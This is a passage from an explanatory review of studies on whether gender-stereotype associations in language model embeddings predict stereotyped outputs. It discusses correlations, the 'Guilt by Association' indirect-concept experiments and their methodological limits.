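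If turning reasoning on or off doesn't change Claude's weights, the vectors it looks up for "Ben" and "office" are the same either way. A concept test on those vectors would give the same score in both cases, even though Claude's answers score very differently with and without reasoning.

### Outputs that change more than representations

Chat models are further trained to answer questions politely and safely, which could make their outputs less stereotyped while leaving most of the associations inside the model. *More of the Same* (2025) reports that newer models no longer follow the pattern of older ones, which associated mostly male occupations with men and mostly female ones with women, and suggests that companies intervened. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023) notes that LLaMA and Mistral decline to say which of two racial groups is more positive, and trains a probe to look for a preference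 in their hidden representations. The Self-Debias method shows that correcting a model's word probabilities can change its outputs without changing the embeddings, but it doesn't show that ordinary safety training works this way.

If it did, embeddings and outputs should agree less in a chat model than in its base model. In *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the outputs and embeddings of three models across seven categories of stereotypes about women. They measured how far the embeddings leaned along a gender direction. For outputs, they had BERT fill in missing words and the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2-7b continue short stories. Agreement was strongest in the chat version, with a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.0008). The correlation in BERT was 0.39 (p = 0.054), and the base version of LLaMA-2 showed an intermediate but inconsistent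 pattern.

This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, but the evidence is weak. The p-values imply about 34 cases for the chat model and 25 for BERT, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.39 could easily be chance. BERT was also tested on a different output task. All seven categories were stereotypes about women, so a chat model that wrote about women in most of its stories would score highly whatever its embeddings contained. Adding matching categories for men would show whether its choices follow the stereotypes. A version of LLaMA-2 that will continue a story may also behave very differently from one that has to answer a direct question about women, where safety training has more influence.

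In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found that, in the language models they studied, the gender represented in a first name's vector matched real statistics on the gender of people with that name. It also shifted when a stereotypically male or female occupation appeared nearby. Names with more feminine vectors often made the model more likely to predict jobs held mostly by women, but the researchers found it difficult to use these vectors to detect bias in the predictions reliably.

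### A concept that is only in the scene

Most tests of a model's outputs attach a stereotype to a person, for example by asking the gender of someone who shops for cosmetics. A concept test on embeddings measures which words tend to appear in similar contexts, which is a looser association. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether such a loose association is enough to influence a model's answer. They collected 124 concepts with a gender stereotype, such as a flower shop, and wrote direct and indirect sentences about each. For example, someone shops at the flower shop in a direct sentence and only walks past it in an indirect one. They then asked nine models for the person's likely gender and compared the answers with those for a control sentence without the concept, such as one about someone walking down the street.

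For concepts that people associate with women, having the person just walk past raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, walking past shifted answers towards the stereotyped gender 73% as much as actively engaging with the concept did.

The researchers also measured the effect without asking about gender at all. They gave four base models only the first sentence and compared the probability that the next word would be female, such as "She", with the probability that it would be male:

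$$\Delta = \log \frac{p(\text{female} \mid \text{concept})}{p(\text{male} \mid \text{concept})} - \log \frac{p(\text{female} \mid \text{control})}{p(\text{male} \mid \text{control})}$$

They reversed the sign for male concepts. The average was 0.81 for the direct sentences and 0.66 for the indirect ones, so merely mentioning the concept almost doubled the odds of the stereotyped gender. The indirect effect ranged from 63% of the direct effect in Qwen 2.5 7B to 92% in Mistral 7B.

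Part of this may be accurate prediction of text. Stories that mention a flower shop may be more likely to be about a woman, and base models learn to predict what writers do. The behaviour could still be harmful, for example if it influenced a model reading an application letter that happens to mention a flower shop. The controls were also imperfect, because concepts with no gender stereotype moved the probabilities slightly towards female words too. This shift cancels in the averages above but could affect the separate results for male and female concepts.

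Chen and colleagues took most of their concepts from the original WEAT lists and checked the labels against GloVe, an older method that produces static vectors. The WEAT association had the expected direction for all 124, so the GloVe vectors indicated which way the newer models' guesses would move on average. But agreement on direction is fairly easy to get here, because they chose concepts with familiar stereotypes. A harder test would check whether the concepts with the strongest associations in GloVe also produce the largest shifts in the models' guesses, and whether each model's own embeddings predict its shifts better than GloVe does.
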